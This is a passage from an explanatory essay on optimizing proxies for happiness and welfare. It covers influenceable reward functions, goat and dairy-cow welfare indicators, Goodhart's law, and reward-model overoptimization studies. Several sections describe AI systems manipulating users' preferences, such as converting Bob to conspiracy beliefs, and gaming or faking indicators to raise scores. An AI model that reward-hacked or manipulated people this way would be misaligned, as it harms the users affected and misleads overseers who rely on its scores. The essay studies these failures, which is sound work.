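Someone also has to decide which parts of a person to treat as delicate. Carroll and colleagues give beliefs and moods as examples of things a designer might not want to give a system an incentive to change. A system meant to make people happier can't treat mood as delicate, because mood is close to what it is supposed to improve. Protecting a person's standards can also be a problem. Grief counselling can help a widower partly by changing what he expects from an ordinary day, and a path-specific objective that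 protects his standards would give the counsellor no credit for that change.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler fix for the recommender, and Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the system influenced them. A happiness program could likewise judge each day by a model of the woman as she was when she signed up, though after ten years she might reasonably question why her earlier preferences still set the standard.

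### Whose evaluation should count?

Engineers usually model a learning system with a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, and a fixed reward function $R$ gives the system a score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the person's *cognitive state*, $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. In their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

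In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob's reward function assigns −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory, and he would want the system never to show him one, even if he later became a believer. Seeing one makes him a believer. His reward function then assigns +100 to the same action, and he would want the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best under both reward functions.

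A designer has to choose whose evaluation counts. The most natural choice for a happiness machine is to let Bob judge each moment as he is at that moment, and add up the results over $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracies loses 100 once and gains 100 twice, which beats leaving him alone. The system converts him even though he objected at the start, and he is sincerely pleased afterwards. Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ in the formula scores every step by Bob's original preferences, while using $\theta_H$ scores every step by his preferences at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

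| Objective | What counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person judges it then | Changing people pays if they give higher scores afterwards |
| Final reward | Everything, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Everything, as the person would have judged it at the start | The system may entrench old preferences or make the later person miserable |
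| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, as the person would have judged it had the system done nothing | The system can't help people improve their judgement, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only from policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | Doing almost nothing may be the only option |
| Myopic reward | Only the next moment | The system is less capable and can still use quick tricks |
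| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that no possible version of the person considers worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only such policy |

The initial-reward objective looks safest for Bob when he starts in his natural state, because the system then leaves him alone. If he already believes conspiracy theories when training begins, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he recovers by chance, it will draw him back into believing them.

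It can also go wrong without any entrenchment. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though poetry wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved. An assistant that optimized only his mood would have ignored his ambition from the start.

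Shortening the system's planning horizon might also help, since a system that considers only the next moment can't plan a long campaign to change someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that partly supports this, for simple cases with two possible cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, the real-time objective will favour the change once the horizon is long enough. But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click but erodes the user's trust later, so a longer horizon can make a recommender drop it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

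ParetoUD is the most cautious objective of the eight. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Natural Bob rejects conspiracies, so the system does nothing. The drawback is that every reachable version of a person has a veto, however strange or unlikely that version is.

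Carroll and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a ninth objective could handle all the examples, because the same numbers can describe a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the action is a piano lesson, which a boy hates at first and later treasures. Many people would want the system to teach the boy and leave Bob alone, but an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that AI systems could help people acceptably without a theory of changing selves, as people manage to do for one another.

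The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Presumably every version of the woman with the boiler wants it repaired, and a happiness program could do a lot of good with tasks like that. But the analysis assumes that the system knows each version's reward function. A program with only ratings out of 10 would first have to work out whether an 8 from the later woman means the same as an 8 from the earlier one.

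### Limiting how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence over people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. People form their preferences partly through the tools they use, so designers should try to govern that influence. They think ParetoUD is so conservative that following it would often mean doing nothing.

Under the proposal, the system still maximizes an estimate of the person's true well-being over time, but only through policies that meet constraints called *meta-preferences*. The system should avoid setting someone's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values. The person should be able to look back at the end and endorse what happened. The system shouldn't worsen factual errors that shape what the person wants. When its estimate of what someone wants is uncertain, it should keep their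 future options open.

The remaining constraint limits the total amount of influence. If $d$ measures the distance between two preference states, $\pi$ is the system's policy and $\pi_0$ is a baseline for comparison, then

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}.$$

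At every step, the system must keep the person's expected preferences within $\delta_{\max}$ of what they would have been under the baseline, and the differences over the whole period must add up to no more than the budget $B$.

Unlike Carroll and colleagues' objectives, the constraint on factual errors separates Bob from the boy at the piano, because conspiracy theories would presumably give Bob false beliefs and piano lessons wouldn't do that to the boy. The constraint protects the woman with the boiler much less. If most people her age really do sleep badly, the program can lower her expectations without telling her anything false.

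She might also endorse the result. Kanwal and Tran use the person's final preference state to judge whether the period went well, which has the same problem as the final-reward objective, because the system has already influenced the person by then. The influence budget limits the damage, but a budget small enough to stop manipulation could also stop good teaching or therapy. They accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that it might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. They say a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where a person's existing path already involves something like addiction.

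Kanwal and Tran don't set the budget or the other thresholds, and they leave open how to measure distance between preference states and how to divide preferences into layers. They describe these as modelling decisions that reflect moral commitments as well as empirical assumptions. The paper gives designers a more useful vocabulary for saying which influence is acceptable, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Designers still have to make the judgement that Carroll and colleagues could not derive from the formal model, using quantities that nobody can yet measure well. The paper is a theoretical sketch and includes no experiment to show how the constraints would work together.

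### The patient who asked to be happier

Doctors have already faced a small version of this problem with a human patient. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When the stimulator needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and, at each setting, asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

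At 1 volt the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts the ratings were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left both happiness and anxiety near normal. The next day he asked to go home a "little happier", but Synofzik refused.

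A program that maximized the happiness rating would not have stopped at 3 volts. Adding the anxiety rating would have helped it reject 5 volts, but the combined score would still have been highest at 4. Preventing the program from raising the rating without changing the man's feelings would not have helped either. As far as anyone could tell, the current really did make him feel wonderful, which is how a happiness program's designers would want it to raise the rating.

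In other patients, clinicians may use a smile or a burst of mirth to help them choose a stimulation setting. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a clinical report, warns that stimulation can also produce an emotional sign directly, which makes the patient's mood harder to read.

Synofzik refused, telling the man that a person should leave room for natural swings in mood so that good events can feel good. He and his colleagues later wrote that they saw nothing necessarily unethical in raising someone's happiness this way, but that the treatment was expensive and there was no good evidence it would benefit the person. They compared the stimulator to a heart pacemaker, whose settings patients don't choose. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, while everyone is an expert on their own disposition.

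Frank's objection has some force, but she also describes a 1986 case that counts against leaving the setting entirely to the patient. An American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device that let her control the current. She discovered that the stimulation was erotic and spent whole days using the device. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. An assessor who judged her welfare by her choices would have concluded that the device did more for her than anything else in her life.

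One patient's case can't settle how much happiness a doctor should provide on request. But Synofzik was in much the same position as the program with the evening question, because he collected the ratings and controlled what produced them. He could refuse the higher setting because nobody was rewarding him for high ratings.

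## Why can an indicator validated by observation fail once it is optimized?

Goats spend more time with their tails up when they expect food than when they are frustrated or alone, as Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott found in *Emotions in goats* (2015). A farmer who sees a lot of raised tails can reasonably take them as a good sign. But if an engineer then put a program in charge of the feed, lights and pens, and rewarded it for every minute that a camera saw a raised tail, raised tails could become worthless as evidence in that barn, even if the research was sound.

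### Validating an indicator of something hidden

A goat's feelings are hidden, so nobody can check its tail against them the way an engineer checks a new thermometer against one she already trusts. *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning, 2023) describes a four-step way around this, using the goat study as an example.

A researcher first assumes a plausible link between the animal's feelings and one indicator. For goats, she might assume that getting food feels good and that seeing food out of reach feels bad. She should have an independent reason to believe this, for instance from evolutionary biology.

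Next, the researcher varies that indicator and looks for a matching change in an indicator of the other type. Access to food is a causal indicator, so she would look at possible effects of the goat's feelings, such as its ear position, calls and heart rate. Taking away the goat's food may make its ears go back. She can't swap the two types of indicator, because moving the goat's ears wouldn't change its access to food.

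A change in ear position might only be a side effect of hunger, so in the third step the researcher repeats the test with a different assumption, such as that goats dislike being separated from the herd. If the ears respond the same way to hunger and to isolation, the two situations probably have a bad feeling in common. Browning stresses that the assumptions must be independent, meaning unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If a worthless indicator has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests' errors are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three.

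In the last step, researchers use the indicators that passed to test others. Once they trust ear position, for example, they can use it to find out whether goats mind a new kind of pen.

The experiment was a little more complicated than Browning's summary of it. Briefer and colleagues compared four situations: a neutral control, waiting for food, frustration over food, and isolation. *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations* used calls from the same kinds of situation and describes how researchers staged them. They trained pairs of goats for three days to expect food, then recorded them on the fourth day as someone approached with a bucket. In the frustration test, one goat watched its neighbour eat. In the isolation test, a goat spent five minutes alone in a pen.

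Browning lists heart rate among the possible indicators of welfare, but Briefer and colleagues used it to measure arousal, or how excited the body is. A goat's heart can race at the sight of a bucket or at the sight of another goat eating from it. *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals* explains that some researchers therefore compare good situations with bad ones while trying to hold arousal constant. Three signs did distinguish good from bad in the goat study, where goats in the positive situation held their ears back less often, kept their tails up for longer and called at a steadier pitch.

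But the only positive situation was waiting for food, so a raised tail may show that a goat wants something, not that it is enjoying itself. The calls are also a less certain indicator than they first seemed, because Baciadonna, Briefer and McElligott (2020), in *Investigation of reward quality-related behaviour as a tool to assess emotions*, found no difference in their acoustic features across positive, negative and neutral conditions. An indicator can fail in a new setting even when nobody is trying to raise it.

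Human self-reports can also supply a starting assumption. Browning describes the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's suggestion to give animals drugs that people have said make them happier or sadder, then look for changes in the animals' play or calls. This assumes that people's reports are accurate enough and that the drugs work the same way in similar brains. Panksepp had a reason to expect the second, because he argued in *Affective consciousness* (2005) that all mammals share the brain systems behind basic emotional feelings. If he was right, part of the evidence for animal indicators comes from human self-reports, and systematic errors in those reports could carry over to the animal indicators.

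### Experimenters intervene, but they don't search

Welfare scientists sometimes intervene, as an AI system does. The goat researchers fed their animals, teased them with food and isolated them. But they chose these treatments because they had reasons to think goats would like or dislike them, and they didn't test thousands of treatments to find the one that raised tails the most.

A program rewarded for raised tails would look for ways to raise them. It might discover that tails go up when a bucket rattles, and then rattle one all day, delivering just enough food to keep the goats expecting more. It might also find that a draught or irritating bedding has the same effect. The experiment supports the claim that making a goat's life better in a certain way raises its tail, but it gives no evidence about these other ways of raising tails. The engineer needs the much stronger converse claim,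 that whatever raises a goat's tail makes its life better.

Browning's third step is also weaker when a program searches for designs that score well. She defends the step with the "no miracles" argument that it would take a miracle for several independent tests to give the same wrong answer. This is good reasoning about a few tests that nobody picked for their results. But suppose that each of five indicators misreads one barn design in 100, independently of the others. All five will misread the same design only once in 10 billion, so an inspector is very unlikely to see it happen. A program with 40 on–off settings can produce about a trillion designs, and all five indicators would misread roughly 100 of them. If the misreadings raise the score enough, the program will choose one of those designs.

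### What random error costs

How much damage a search does depends on what kind of error the indicator has. In the simplest case, the proxy score $U$ is the animal's true welfare $V$ plus an error $X$ that has nothing to do with welfare:

$$U = V + X.$$

Let welfare $V$ and error $X$ both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 is an ordinary barn. The program finds a barn that scores 4. Because the two distributions are identical, welfare and error each account for half of the score on average, so the expected welfare is 2.

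More generally, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that welfare's share of the score is its share of the total variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The engineer who expected a 4 will be disappointed, but the goats will be doing well, since a welfare of 2 is higher than in about 98% of barns. If she knows the two variances, she can halve every score in advance. A higher score still means higher expected welfare, however hard the program searches. If all errors were like this, a program could safely optimize the measures that inspectors use.

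Combining indicators helps considerably here. If the program uses the average of $k$ indicators with independent errors, the variance of the averaged error falls to $1/k$, so welfare's share of the score rises to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/k} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With four indicators, welfare makes up 80% of the score. But indicators often share errors. Running, for example, raises both cortisol and heart rate. If every pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the averaged error is $\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$. As $k$ grows, this approaches $r$ instead of zero, so welfare's share cannot exceed $1/(1+r)$.

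| Number of indicators | Welfare's share, $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 74% | 63% |
| 20 | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 67% |

When the errors are strongly correlated, going from five indicators to 20 barely helps. One indicator whose errors have a different cause would help more than those 15 extra ones. Browning asks for this independence in her starting assumptions.

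### When a rare error is very large

The result changes if the error is occasionally enormous. In this version, the two bell curves stay the same, but one barn design in 10,000 also confuses the camera in a way that adds 100 points to its score. The program picks at random from all the designs that score above a cut-off, and a higher cut-off means it is optimizing harder.

| Cut-off score | Average welfare of the chosen barn |
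|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.0 |

Searching harder helps the goats at first, because faulty cameras are much rarer than good barns that score above 4. But scores above 8 from working cameras are far rarer than faulty cameras, so nearly every design that passes the highest cut-off has a faulty camera, and its goats are no better off than in a barn chosen at random. A researcher who had tested 50 designs beforehand would have had a 99.5% chance of not encountering the fault.

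Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually only one of them is extreme. If the error is independent of welfare and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of welfare, then

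$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V],$$

so the hardest possible search is no better than choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected welfare instead keeps rising without limit, as long as welfare itself has no upper limit. That last condition may not hold for a goat.

Trainers of language models often try to contain such errors by penalizing a system for departing from its original behaviour. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new systems choose each action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A system can behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally take an action with an extremely high score, which can raise its average score without limit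 while barely increasing the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two *reward models*, networks trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer people will prefer. One model scored 30,000 strings of random text and the other scored 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Both sets of scores looked roughly like a bell curve, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to outweigh the KL penalty. This is fairly reassuring about the two models, but Kwa and colleagues say that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

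Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because they stop at 10. This ceiling limits how large the error can get, but it doesn't make the program select for honest answers.

The worst outcome so far has been a wasted search. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the *weak* form of the problem, and call it *strong* when optimizing the measure does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes the problem without assuming independence.

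If the error is not independent of welfare, selecting for a high score can reduce welfare even when both are normally distributed. Suppose the barn has a fixed budget, so that spending on gadgets that raise tails leaves less money for feed. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with welfare, expected welfare falls by 0.25 points for each extra point of score, and a barn that scores 4 has an expected welfare of −1.

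### When the program makes the error itself

In these examples, the program chose from a list of designs whose errors already existed. A program that can act on the barn can also create new ones. How easily the program can make the indicator go wrong then matters more than how often the indicator goes wrong by chance.

Suppose that five hours of work will raise a goat's welfare by one point, along with every indicator of it, and that faking a point on a single indicator takes one hour. A program that has ten hours and is scored on one indicator can gain two points by helping the goat or ten by faking, so it fakes. If the program is instead scored on the average of several indicators that must be faked separately, faking a one-point rise takes one hour per indicator. With more than five indicators, helping the goat raises the average faster.

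This gives a different reason to use many indicators. Under the random-error model, variety helps because independent mistakes cancel out. Here it helps by making the score harder to fake, but only if the program has to fake each indicator separately. If one sedative quiets an animal's calls, slows its heart and relaxes its face, adding more of these signs to the score doesn't make it harder to fake. In people, praise and steady reassurance might increase mood ratings, smiles and hours of use all at once, whether or not the person's life got better.

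### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now the usual name for the tendency of measures to fail when they become targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

| Kind | What goes wrong | In the barn |
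|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The best-scoring pen was partly lucky that week |
| Extremal | An extreme score comes from conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the link | Tails are up day and night in a barn unlike any that researchers studied |
| Causal | An action changes the measure or breaks its connection with the goal | A strap holds the tails up |
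| Adversarial | Another agent with its own aims exploits the measure | A contractor paid per raised tail fits the straps |

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal failure with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Their plainest example of causal failure is a teacher who improves a class's results by altering the marks. For adversarial failure, they use the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill and there were soon more than before. These kinds of failure often occur together. A program that rewords a question to get happier answers is a causal failure because it manipulates the measure. It may also be an adversarial one, if from its designers' point of view the program is an agent with a slightly different goal.

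Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest to deal with, since a Bayesian can discount a high score in advance, as the engineer did by halving it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because a system can behave well over the whole tested range and then change abruptly beyond it, so no discount based on ordinary barns will correct for it. To deal with causal failure, the engineer has to know how the program raised the score.

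*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because in the regressional case the score still points in the right direction, so nothing collapses in the way Goodhart described. But averaging many indicators works best against regressional failure, so anyone who thinks of Goodhart's law mainly as noise will trust averaging too much.

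### What happened to optimized reward models

Language-model researchers have measured this kind of failure directly. The best-known curves come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used models from the GPT-3 series. These models were small and weak by current standards, so the exact curves are now mostly of historical interest.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed. They called this model's scores the *gold* reward. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

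They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

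where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gains and the $\beta$ term the later losses. In the best-of-$n$ formula the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, it would rise to 2.5 at a distance of 5 and return to zero at 10. The proxy's own score kept going up, so someone who watched only that score would have had no idea that the peak had passed.

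Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty worked much like stopping training early.

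Independent random error can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with that kind of error alone, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal failure. Their example is a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They didn't expect to see adversarial failure because their models weren't capable of it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

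The study also leaves out a problem that would be central to a happiness program, where the target is hidden. The researchers could look up their gold standard, a number, at any time, but nobody can look up how someone feels. If the same curve applied to measured happiness, nobody could therefore plot it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between what people choose in comparisons and what they really intend.

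*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reproduced the rise and fall under reinforcement learning with openly available models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit results from methods that train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. So a separate scoring network that a system can exploit isn't the only source of the problem. Researchers are still working out the size of the effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

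### Do several reward models work better than one?

Machine-learning researchers have tried the welfare scientist's approach of combining several imperfect measures. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained sets of five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the five scores in three ways. One rule took the average. A second took the lowest score, so that a single sceptical model could block a bad answer. The third took the average and subtracted a penalty for disagreement,

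$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}(R_i),$$

where $R_i$ are the five scores, $\bar{R}$ is their average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

As in the earlier study, a larger reward model stood in for the humans. Coste and colleagues also ran versions in which they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, to imitate disagreements between real people. With the two cautious rules, best-of-$n$ sampling did not overoptimize even when the system chose from 12,500 answers. Plain averaging did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning was harder to control, and the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

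These results are encouraging and suggest that how we combine indicators can matter, as well as how many we use. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using comparisons made by real people. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network (one first trained on a large body of general text) would share its mistakes. They therefore pretrained five networks from scratch and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size.

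On ordinary test data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones, when judging summaries of online posts, averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A validation study would have given no reason to prefer one to another. But when two models built from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Their scores diverged further as a system was trained to maximize the score from one of them. Accuracy on ordinary cases had revealed very little about what each model would reward once a system was trained to maximize its score.

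Combining reward models improved the results, especially when the models were more varied. In the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues chose summaries by best-of-$n$ sampling and used a larger reward model to compare them with the original system's. The summaries won 85.3% of the time when chosen with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained network, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

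None of this prevented the failures that all the reward models shared. Training for helpfulness against an ensemble raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries roughly doubled in length when trainers rewarded general quality. When trainers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. All five models scored these answers highly, so a penalty for disagreement between them would have done little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads a system to produce answers very different from those in the human comparisons, and that all the reward models extrapolate to such answers in the same mistaken way.

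The limit of $1/(1+r)$ describes part of this, but it treats the correlation as fixed. A search raises the correlation because it selects answers on which the errors agree. Five reward models whose errors are nearly independent on ordinary text may have almost perfectly correlated errors on the text that a system ends up writing.

Animal welfare indicators are more varied than five networks trained on the same comparisons. A hormone level, a limp and a choice between two pens depend on different parts of the animal, so it would probably be harder for a program to shift them all together. The ensemble results may therefore understate how well combining such indicators would work. They are still a reason for caution about an AI system that combines several readings of the same conversation and treats them as independent evidence.

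Designers were still changing how they built reward models in 2025, when *UMM-RM* proposed merging several specialized networks into a single reward model. The paper observes that single models can inherit systematic biases, and its review of earlier work points to the importance of diverse reward signals.

Developers can also repeat the validation during optimization by periodically collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model on the kinds of answers the system now gives. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. Going from ten rounds to 100 therefore adds only as much as going from one to ten. Retraining also doesn't reduce the regressional part of the error, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the $\alpha$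 term.

Goat researchers could do something similar by returning to the engineer's barn every few months to test whether raised tails still go with good treatment. They would need goats that the program hadn't yet fitted with straps. For a program that talks to people, people have to supply the new comparisons, and those who know its current behaviour best are the ones it has been talking to.

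## Have animal welfare indicators ever been under pressure themselves?

Many people who keep animals gain from good welfare scores. Dairy farms in Portugal can earn a welfare certificate that sets their milk apart for shoppers who care how cows live, and Spain and Finland have certified farms with the same kind of protocol. Breeders also decide which animals reproduce, and keepers change animals' surroundings and sometimes their bodies.

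Certification reduces two of the differences between animal welfare assessment and an AI that raises measured happiness. A farmer, like the AI, can act on the individuals whose welfare someone is measuring. A farmer who needs a certificate also has a reason to look for ways to raise the indicators, which nobody was doing when researchers validated them.

### From 49 measures to one category

The certificates rely on a scheme that grew out of a European research project. Welfare Quality's *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) sorts farms into four categories. It gives more weight to the animals' condition and behaviour than earlier schemes, which mostly scored how farmers designed and managed their barns.

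*Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* (Lardy, Botreau and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scoring works. An inspector collects 49 measures, such as the share of lame cows and the flow of water from the drinkers. Formulas turn these into scores from 0 to 100 on 11 criteria, and then on four principles. The principle scores determine whether the farm is rated "excellent", "enhanced", "acceptable" or "not classified".

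| Principle | Criteria for dairy cows |
|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of prolonged hunger, absence of prolonged thirst |
| Good housing | Comfort around resting, ease of movement |
| Good health | Absence of injuries, absence of disease, absence of pain from procedures such as dehorning |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour, other behaviour such as grazing, relationship with people, positive emotional state |

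Anyone who combines scores has to decide how much *compensation* to allow, meaning how far good results on one measure can offset bad results on another. A plain average allows a lot, since a farm with 0 for health and 100 for housing gets the same score as one with 50 for both. Welfare Quality's designers wanted less compensation, so they combined criteria into principles using a *Choquet integral*, a type of weighted average that can give low scores extra influence. They also set minimum scores for each rating category. *Obtaining an animal welfare status in Norwegian dairy herds* (Barry, Ellingsen-Dalskau and colleagues, 2023) reports that, under the current thresholds, a farm needs more than 55 on every principle and more than 80 on two of them to be rated excellent.

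The scheme had many varied indicators, and rules to stop a good score from hiding a bad one, but it still turned out to have serious weaknesses.

### A result that followed the water supply

*Navigating the iceberg* (Heath, Browne and colleagues, 2014) assessed 92 dairy farms in England and Wales to find an "iceberg indicator", a single measure that would reliably predict the overall result and so make inspections shorter. Absence of prolonged thirst, on its own, put 88% of the farms in the right category, and models with more measures generally predicted no better. All the farms were either acceptable or enhanced, so random guessing would have put about half of them in the right category.

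In theory, an inspector could have checked only the drinkers and finished in 15 minutes. But Heath and colleagues thought the water score's dominance compromised the scheme's credibility and was probably an unintended result of how the scheme combined its measures.

The thirst criterion's influence is also odd, because inspectors record the number, size, cleanliness and flow of the drinkers rather than thirst itself, which makes it a causal indicator. The original rules ran these facts through a decision tree with only seven possible outcomes, so one extra drinker could move a farm to another branch and raise its score sharply, and installing a drinker is much faster than curing a lame herd.

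The disease criterion had nearly the opposite fault, because it hardly registered a severe outbreak. For each disease, the scheme compared the share of affected cows with a warning threshold and an alarm threshold twice as high, then added up the warnings and alarms. Lardy and colleagues give the example of a herd in which half the cows have mastitis, an udder infection, but no other disease is present. That herd had one alarm out of eight possible problems and scored 64.5 out of 100 for absence of disease. Barry and colleagues put the alarm threshold for mastitis at 17.5%. Further infections above that threshold did not lower the score, so a herd with 18% of its cows affected scored the same as one with 50%.

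A manager who cared only about the category would therefore have bought a drinker before calling the vet. These studies show that someone could exploit the scheme, but not that any farmer did. Heath and colleagues scored farms as they found them, and the mastitis herd is hypothetical, so the faults could have come entirely from the scheme's formulas.

### Repairing the formula

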